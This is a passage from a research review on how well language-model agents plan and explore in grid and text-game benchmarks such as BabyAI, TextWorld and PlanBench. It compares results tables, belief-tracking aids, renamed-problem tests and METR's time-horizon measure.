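The three fixed layouts are an easy one with a single barrier to walk around, a medium one with an S-shaped channel and dead-end bays, and a hard maze with several branches. The shortest route to the goal is 24 to 26 moves in each. The table gives navigation results for five of the nine models when the prompt included five worked examples. Brackets show the average number of moves in successful runs.

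| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (44) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (28) | 100% (46) | 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (28) | 0% | 100% (50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% (160) | 8% (183) | 54% (123) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (37) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

The percentages are consistent with 13 runs per model and layout, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top two models and most of the others is far too large to be chance. Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute it to training in reasoning rather than to size. Reasoning training is not the whole explanation, because two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-QwQ-32B, mostly failed. GPT-5-mini, oddly, never solved the medium layout but always solved the hard one. With only three grids, a single trap in one of them can decide a model's score.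 All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

Sandfuchs and colleagues compared the models with random moves and with the shortest route on the complete map, but did not run a classical planning program with the same tiles hidden. GPT-5's 44 moves in the medium layout are about 75% more than the shortest route, and some of that excess is unavoidable for any agent that has to find the way. In Huang and colleagues' nine-room games, the program that walked to the nearest unvisited room also needed 75% more actions than the program with the map. The two worlds differ too much for a direct comparison, but running a program such as D\* Lite, which recalculates the shortest route whenever new tiles appear, in the same layout as GPT-5 would show how much of the model's detour was avoidable.

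Many of the models preferred to go up or right. In a corner with walls above and to the right, such a model can repeat the same few moves for more than a hundred turns. The preference was strongest in the exploration task, which has no goal. Without examples, six of the nine models revealed less of the easy grid than the 54% that random moves revealed, and several got stuck in its upper-right corner.

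The harness may make these loops harder to escape. Revealed tiles stay on the map, so the model doesn't have to remember the layout, but the prompt contains only the current map, the previous one and the last action. A model that has circled the same four tiles twenty times has no record of it. Sandfuchs and colleagues chose the short history because longer ones had caused confusion and looping in their trials. Including a list of visited tiles in the prompt would test whether missing memory keeps the loops going.

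The study also has no condition with the whole map visible, so it can't show that the hidden tiles cause the loops. Models can get stuck on visible maps too, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the MultiNet mazes. Some evidence does suggest that hidden information causes wasted moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that even frontier models backtracked needlessly in partly hidden grids, which is one reason its main experiments use visible ones.

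Other tests change several things at once. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) also gives the agent a 5×5 window, on a 9×9 grid, but adds unreliable observations and tiles whose type is decided at random when the agent measures them. Measuring carries a penalty. An agent that fails may have explored badly, trusted a false reading or been unlucky, so the hidden part of the map is only one possible cause.

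### A program that tracks the belief state

If models have trouble keeping track of what is still unknown, a separate program could do it for them. World models like PriorZero's usually predict only the result of an action. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) adds a second function that lets the agent query the current state, including the parts it hasn't seen.

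They wrote such a program by hand for BabyAI, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The BabyAI version covers four of BALROG's five tasks, all set in a single room of 6×6 tiles. It reads the same text as the agent and records each tile and object on a map. Once the agent has seen two adjacent walls, the program can work out where the room's borders are. It then gives equal probability to every tile where the target could still be and updates these probabilities as in the three-box example, with up to 36 tiles in place of the three boxes.

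The agent can ask at any time where an object is, without using a step. If the object is still out of sight, the answer gives the number of possible tiles, the probability of each, the nearest ones and the direction with most of the probability. The agent can also ask for the map or ask whether it has already seen a particular spot.

Kumar and colleagues compared four versions of each agent: one with no aids, one with the belief program, one with a checker that blocks impossible actions before they use up a step, and one with both aids. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two styles of prompt. Agents with both aids did better than those with neither in every combination of model, prompt and game. On BabyAI, the checker made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely tries impossible actions, but the belief program helped it substantially. They plot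 average reward against steps used but give no table of numbers, and they ran Claude only once.

It is less clear that the gain comes from tracking uncertainty, because the program also has information that the unaided agent lacks. In BabyAI, this includes the size of the room and the fact that the target never starts within two steps of the agent. If the agent starts far enough from the walls, the second fact alone rules out 13 of the 36 tiles. The program also provides a map, so part of the benefit may come from better memory.

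In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but not BabyAI, Kumar and colleagues tested whether memory alone explains the belief program's gains. They gave Llama and Qwen a version of the program that records everything the agent has seen but returns only "not yet observed" when asked about an unseen object. This version helped in some cases, but the full program consistently helped more, so memory doesn't account for the whole gain in these two games.

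The full program, however, adds a list of possible locations taken from the game's placement rules. One ALFWorld task is to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The kitchen has 25 places to search, and the rules allow an egg in only seven of them. Without the belief program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched cabinets, drawers and shelves until its 30 steps ran out, but with it, Claude found the egg in the garbage can and finished in 20 steps. One could separate the value of the rules from the value of updating a belief by putting the list of allowed places in the prompt and leaving the updating to the model.

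Kumar and colleagues tested how much the probabilities themselves help. They changed ALFWorld so that each type of object was much more likely to be in some of its allowed places than in others. One group of agents received the possible places with their probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without probabilities. Both groups had similar success rates, but the agents with probabilities finished their tasks sooner.

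In the skewed distribution that Kumar and colleagues used, the probability of the place ranked $k$ is proportional to $k^{-1.25}$. With seven possible places, the most likely one has a 46% chance and the least likely 4%. An agent that searches in order of probability needs 2.4 searches on average, while one that knows only the list of places needs 4. Language models can evidently use such numbers when a program calculates them, but calculating them unaided is a different skill.

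### Agent-BRACE

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to maintain its own beliefs about the game world, using two copies of a small model. After every step, the first copy rewrites a list of short statements about the world, for example that the east exit leads to the hallway. Each statement has one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" down to "doubtful" and "unknown". The second copy receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, and chooses the action. It doesn't receive the history of the game, so the list also serves as its memory.

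These labels only approximate a belief state. In the three-box game, "possible" fits box B both before and after the agent finds A empty, although B has become more likely. The labels of competing statements also don't have to add up to a fixed total. But the method works with free text and doesn't need a programmer to list all the states in advance.

Training begins with examples by GPT-5.4 mini, which teach the first copy the format. Both copies then learn by reinforcement, with a reward for winning. The first copy is also rewarded for statements that a judge model finds consistent with the game's true state, which the agent never sees. Singh and colleagues trained only on Quest games with two to four rooms. In Quest, a TextWorld game, the player has to find and use objects in a set order. They then tested on larger Quest games, Treasure Hunter and cooking games, with 200 games of each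 type and a limit of 100 steps.

The table shows success rates as percentages. PABU is an earlier method that keeps a record of the agent's progress and selected past observations. The last row for each model gives results for a version of Agent-BRACE with only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown".

| Model | Agent | Quest | Treasure Hunter | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
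| | Plain reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| | PABU | 73.0 | 72.5 | 33.0 | 59.5 |
| | Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| | Agent-BRACE, two labels | 76.0 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| | PABU | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| | Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
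| | Agent-BRACE, two labels | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 |

Agent-BRACE beats plain reinforcement learning by 14.5 points on average with the smaller model and by 5.3 with the larger one. The gains carry over from Quest to Treasure Hunter, which also depends on navigation. On cooking games, Qwen3-4B does no better with Agent-BRACE than without any training, and 6.5 points worse than with plain reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's success rate is 30.7% with Agent-BRACE and 27.9% with plain reinforcement learning. These are very small models, and the strongest current models get full marks on the cooking games in TALES without such help.

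The two-label version is the most informative comparison for uncertainty because it gets the same training and differs only in how finely it can grade a statement. The five extra labels add 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger one. A version that instead writes an ordinary summary of past events did far worse, averaging 39.4% and 45.3%. But Singh and colleagues did not train the summarising model, so that gap reflects the missing training as well as the missing labels. When they kept the labels and left only the belief model untrained, the averages were 51.3% and 56.7%.

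Removing the judge model's rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 88% to 72% on Quest but raised it from 69% to 82% on cooking games, above every other agent in the table. More accurate beliefs, as the judge measures them, don't always lead to better play.

Singh and colleagues also checked how well the labels match the truth. They converted each label to a probability and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Over the first 14 steps of an episode, the score improved from 0.40 to 0.28. Singh and colleagues describe this as better than chance (0.25), but it is slightly worse.

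This is partly because the conversion counts "unknown" as a probability of zero. Early in an episode, 68% of the statements labeled "unknown" were true, so they contributed an average error of 0.68, when a probability of 50% would have contributed 0.25. The labels at the top of the scale were much more reliable. At least 95% of "confirmed" statements and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true, and the share of statements labeled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% as the agent explored.

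## Whether the scores measure general planning ability

Hiding or revealing the map changes only one demand on an agent, but an ordinary TextWorld or BabyAI score combines five: reading the text, exploring, remembering, knowing the rules and planning. A score alone is therefore not enough to show whether a model can plan.

### One score, several skills

Suppose an agent needs all five skills to win, and each skill is good enough in 90% of games, independently of the others. The agent then wins about 59% of its games (0.9⁵), and perfect planning would raise this only to 66%. A loss is therefore weak evidence of bad planning, but a win is better evidence of good planning if the games require planning, because the agent must have planned well enough in every game it won. Malek and colleagues suspect that researchers disagree about planning partly because they treat overall scores as planning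 scores.

Different kinds of result support different claims:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High success with a hidden map | The model has every skill that these games require | Whether the games required planning |
| Low success with a hidden map | Some skill is missing | Which one |
| Low success with the map and the rules in the prompt | The model can't work out the route in the form that the test demands | Whether it could with more reasoning, feedback or a program |
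| A gap between the same problems with and without the map | Exploring and remembering cost the model something | Whether its plans would work in other worlds |
| High success after training on the same levels | The model can learn these levels | Whether it learned to plan or learned a rule |

Planning may not be a single skill either. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to ACPBench Hard, a test with 1,040 questions about formally stated planning problems. Some questions ask which actions are possible in a state, what state an action produces or whether a given plan works. Others ask whether any plan could reach a certain state, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The team tested eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which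 the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty for each ability. The researchers call the ability to work out single actions and their results "operational reasoning", and the ability to judge what is reachable "structural enumeration". Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed. The grid experiments fit this pattern, since strong models were much better at predicting the result of a given action sequence than at finding a route.

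Huang, Zhang and colleagues also had models record in files the states they still had to explore, the states they had visited and the dead ends. Malek and colleagues think their own models failed on crowded grids because they lacked such a record. But seven of the eight models that could use the files were no more accurate with the record than with ordinary reasoning, so the lack of a record is probably not the whole problem.

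The evidence for two abilities is moderate. The formula correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting when it used two abilities, and 84.7% when it used one. The evidence that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other is weaker than it appears. The rival formula adds the abilities before subtracting a single difficulty, $\sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$. Each model's two abilities then add up to a single number, so this is the same as the one-ability formula and had no real chance of fitting better. A fair rival would let each type of question weight the abilities differently.

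### Tasks that need no planning

Planning here means choosing an action by working out where a sequence of actions would lead. Many tasks in these worlds don't require that. On BabyAI's GoToLocal, the agent can turn until the object is straight ahead and walk up to it. A program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room solved all 100 of the nine-room Coin Collector games, so a language model's 100% score on the same games could come from equally simple behaviour.

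A task with a long solution may not need planning. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. Yet a player can solve it without looking ahead by moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, then making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeating these two steps.

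The need for a detour is a better sign that a mission tests planning, because the agent has to take steps away from the goal. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rarely solved visible grids that required a long detour. A benchmark could first run a simple rule on all its missions, then report models' scores separately for the missions where the rule fails.

### What the worlds leave out

Researchers who want to generalise from these worlds need to know which features of real tasks they lack. The two worlds differ on this more than their similar reputation suggests:

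| Feature | TextWorld's generated games | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Large worlds | The tester sets the size; published tests go up to 40 rooms | No, at most nine rooms with 324 floor tiles |
| A world that changes by itself | No | No |
| Other agents | No | No |
| Unclear goals | The game can hide the goal, but the goal is always exact | The goal is exact, though the sentence often omits necessary steps |
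| Chance | Only in the starting layout | Only in the starting layout |
| Costly mistakes | Yes, for example using the wrong appliance in a cooking game | Rarely, because the agent can undo almost anything |

In these worlds, an agent that can't see the layout needs probabilities for where things are, but not for the effects of its actions, which are deterministic. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so old observations stay true until then. A model that does well under these conditions may still do badly where things change without it, for example when a door it left open has since closed.

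Goals in these games also rarely interfere with each other. Each step in a TextWorld quest depends only on the step before. In Blocksworld, a classic stacking puzzle, putting one block where it belongs can bury another that the player needs later, so the difficulty lies in ordering the subgoals. BabyAI has a little of this interference, for example when a ball blocks a corridor.

Automatic scoring requires exact goals, because a program can check only what somebody has defined. A request such as "make the kitchen presentable" would need a judge. Hand-written adventures and NetHack resemble real tasks more closely in several ways, such as having other characters, and models score much lower in both. But those games are also longer and require more knowledge, so it is unclear from the scores which of these features makes them harder for models.

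### Remembered games and fresh ones

On the first step of *Zork I*, the summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues accept that part of the score on such well-documented games comes from following a remembered plan, and they recommend newly written games that are kept private.

Generated worlds can prevent models from having seen the test instances in training, but only if the tester generates new ones. The ten TextWorld games in TALES come from a 2018 competition, so current models may have seen them in training. Cui and colleagues have also published their recordings of models playing these games. Malek and colleagues used the first 20 prime numbers as the random seeds for their grids, and warn that training on the expert solutions they released would contaminate the public seeds.

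A new seed changes the layout, the colours and the mission, but not the rules. BabyAI's code and level names have been public for years, and Malek and colleagues can't rule out that models saw descriptions of the rules, or even expert solutions, during training. They consider this a limited threat because a remembered solution doesn't fit a new grid, and because models still did poorly on long routes. Knowledge of the rules could still raise scores on short missions, but it can also hurt when the rules change. In the MultiNet mazes, which changed the rule for keys, Claude Opus 5.5 kept trying to pick up keys the way that works in standard MiniGrid.

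Such knowledge is a serious confound for the claim that a model can plan in unfamiliar worlds, though not for the claim that it can carry out tasks in BabyAI. The usual remedy is to keep the problem the same and change its names. TextWorld's "basic" theme, which uses plain labels, already comes close to this.

### Whether language models plan unaided

The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. He writes in *Communications of the ACM* that his group tested GPT-3 in 2022 on problems modelled on the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and found much weaker results than anecdotes had suggested. The group repeated the tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, he concludes that nothing in the way people train or use language models suggests principled reasoning. He proposes having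 models suggest plans and a reliable outside program check them.

The strongest evidence that language models assemble plans from familiar text comes from renaming the parts of a problem. Kambhampati and his colleagues built PlanBench, which states formal planning problems in English. One of its domains, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives every action and relation a meaningless name. The new names make the problems no harder for a program that searches for a plan, but they should make them harder for a model that relies on familiar text. Early models did worse on the renamed problems.

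Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) repeat the test in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replacing a growing share of the names in Blocksworld problems without changing any optimal plan. The share of the model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all the names were new. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules forbid. The problems were small, with optimal plans of at most 12 steps, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

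Stronger models lose much less. Corrêa's team ran models without tools on 360 new planning-competition problems, once with ordinary names and once with random strings. The table shows how many problems each solved:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
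| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle behind the random strings, for example Sokoban from its grid and pushing moves. This might have let it use what it had learned about the puzzle. It consistently recognised four of the eight problem types and never recognised the other four. Its total fell by 7 on both the recognised types (from 104 to 97) and the others (from 141 to 134), so recognition doesn't seem to account for its success.

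Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the classical planner comes from two problem types, Childsnack and Spanner, whose solutions repeat the same pattern of actions. Gemini solved 89 of these 90 problems and the planner solved 53. On the other six types, the planner solved 181 of 270 and Gemini solved 156, slightly fewer than the other two planners as well. A model that spots the pattern can write a very long plan without much search. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for an elevator problem, had 1,729 steps. Still, a system that can't plan should produce far fewer than 156 valid plans on the less repetitive problems, some of which planning programs also fail to solve.

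PlanBench is now too easy for some models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while Corrêa's team used up to 477 blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of four PlanBench problem sets unaided, and that adding a planning program made no difference. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the program, perhaps because by default it answers without reasoning.

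Other recent evidence still favours the sceptics. Nearly all the models tested on *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) scored below 65%, and they often failed to identify which actions were possible in a given state. The claim that language models can't plan unaided no longer holds for the strongest reasoning models. But Kambhampati's advice to check their plans, as Corrêa's team did with a validator for every plan, still applies, because there is no guarantee that a model's plan is valid or that it will find a plan when one exists.

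### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Another dispute concerns why models fail on long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that the cause is a limit in reasoning. They tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, at increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. A lack of room for the answer wouldn't explain either result.

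*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests confuse reasoning with output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The point about output limits applies only to the largest puzzles. If a move takes ten tokens, the models' budget of 64,000 tokens holds 6,400 moves, too few for 13 disks (8,191 moves). But the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning were nearly always wrong from eight disks on, and eight disks take only 255 moves.

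Sinha and colleagues offer a different explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Models on the long puzzles follow the right plan for many moves before they fail, which suggests that they know the plan but make mistakes carrying it out. To test execution alone, the team gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words served as the plan, so the model didn't have to work one out. When it answered without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

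When the team then put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, except for those that reasoned before each answer. When a model had to process a whole list of words in one reply, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so the figures are a minimum for what current models can do.

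Errors in execution are a plausible cause of failure on the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move. They explain much less of the failure on the visible grids of LLM-BabyBench, where the model has to find the route itself and the answer is only 20 or 30 actions long. If a model remembers the solution to a Jericho game, the game is closer to the dictionary test, because the model mostly has to carry out a known plan.

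*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues for a third explanation, that a model reasoning one step at a time prefers moves that look good immediately. In worlds with fixed rules and no chance events, agents that reasoned this way left the right path early and rarely got back to it. Agents that compared whole sequences of actions before choosing stayed on the path much longer and recovered more often. Jev's tendency to avoid moving away from the goal in FrozenLake looks like the same fault.

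Experimenters can distinguish errors in choosing a move from errors in working out its result. *LEAD* (2026) states the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt and requires the model to write down each move and the resulting position. A wrong move from a correctly stated position is an error of choice, and a wrong position after a legal move is an error of execution. In BabyAI, the same method would require the model to write the agent's new position and direction after every action in its plan.

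### Whether game scores predict other results

If TextWorld and BabyAI measured general planning ability, models that do well in them should also do well on other tasks that need planning, but most of the evidence comes from one family of games. In TALES, for example, performance on the easier games predicts which models gain from more time in the hard ones, but all of these are text games run with the same harness.

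The game scores barely reflect a recent gain on software tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In TALES, both models have full marks on TextWorld and ALFWorld, so those scores could not rise. On the harder Jericho games, the score over the first 100 steps rose only from 16.8 to 17.8.

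Rankings can also reverse between game worlds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly tied in TALES, scoring 61.3 and 61.2, but their planning horizons (L50) on LLM-BabyBench's visible grids are 9 and 25 actions. TALES ran both models with reasoning, while LLM-BabyBench used their default settings, so the reversal probably reflects the settings more than any difference in planning ability.

A high correlation across many models between BabyAI scores and success on other planning tasks would be weak evidence by itself that BabyAI measures planning. Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so their BabyAI scores would also correlate with their scores on tests that need no planning, such as spelling. A useful comparison would control for general ability, for example by checking whether BabyAI scores predict success better on tasks that need planning than on tasks that don't.

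Transfer of training is a stricter test. Training on TextWorld's Quest games helped Agent-BRACE in Treasure Hunter but not reliably in cooking games, and Carta and colleagues' BabyAI agents lost most of their skill when the commands were renamed. Neither study measured transfer to tasks outside games. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses a suitable design for measuring such transfer, training models on formal planning problems and then testing them, without further training, on logic questions, trip planning and calendar scheduling.

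### Grid moves and working hours

The planning horizon and METR's time horizon look alike, since both give a length at which success falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks, records how long they take, and fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the human working time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

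$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the probability is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, so it does not describe how long the model works or how many actions it takes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) draws a similar contrast between METR's measure, which covers whole tasks, and error rates on single easy steps.

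METR's recent time horizon estimates are uncertain. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May it added a warning that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling rate hardly depends on how one treats the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

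The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for the models than tasks taking 30, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Counting actions has the same weakness, since a 25-action route along a clear corridor is much easier to find than a 25-action route with a long detour.

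Claude Opus 4.6's L50 on visible grids is 25 actions. If a person needs one minute to trace a route of that length, the model's horizon in METR's units would be one minute on the grids and 12 hours on software, a ratio of 720. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so the two figures are compatible, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

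Most of the gap between the grid results and METR's results probably comes from test conditions. On the grids, the model wrote its whole route in one reply, and any collision could ruin the plan. It ran at a default setting that probably involved no extended reasoning. In METR's tasks, an agent can run its code, read the error and try again. It can also write programs, and a short breadth-first search would solve every grid in the Plan task. Training may also matter. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

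The grid result is therefore a poor guide to how long a task an agent can finish. It measures how far a model can work out a route in one pass, without feedback or tools, which matters when an agent has to commit to a plan before seeing any results. A 12-hour time horizon doesn't show that the model could plan twelve hours of work in advance, since it may finish such tasks through many short plans and corrections. It is also weak evidence of how the model would do on tasks where a mistake can't be undone or nobody can check the result quickly.

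METR's latest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks, bear on that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

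Both horizons also hide how much a model's success varies between tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's repeated attempts on the grids were similarly consistent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks that the model can and can't do, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

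Researchers could use existing benchmarks to measure how much feedback and tools contribute to the gap. They could let a model run code while it solves the grids, and have the same model write its software solutions without running anything.
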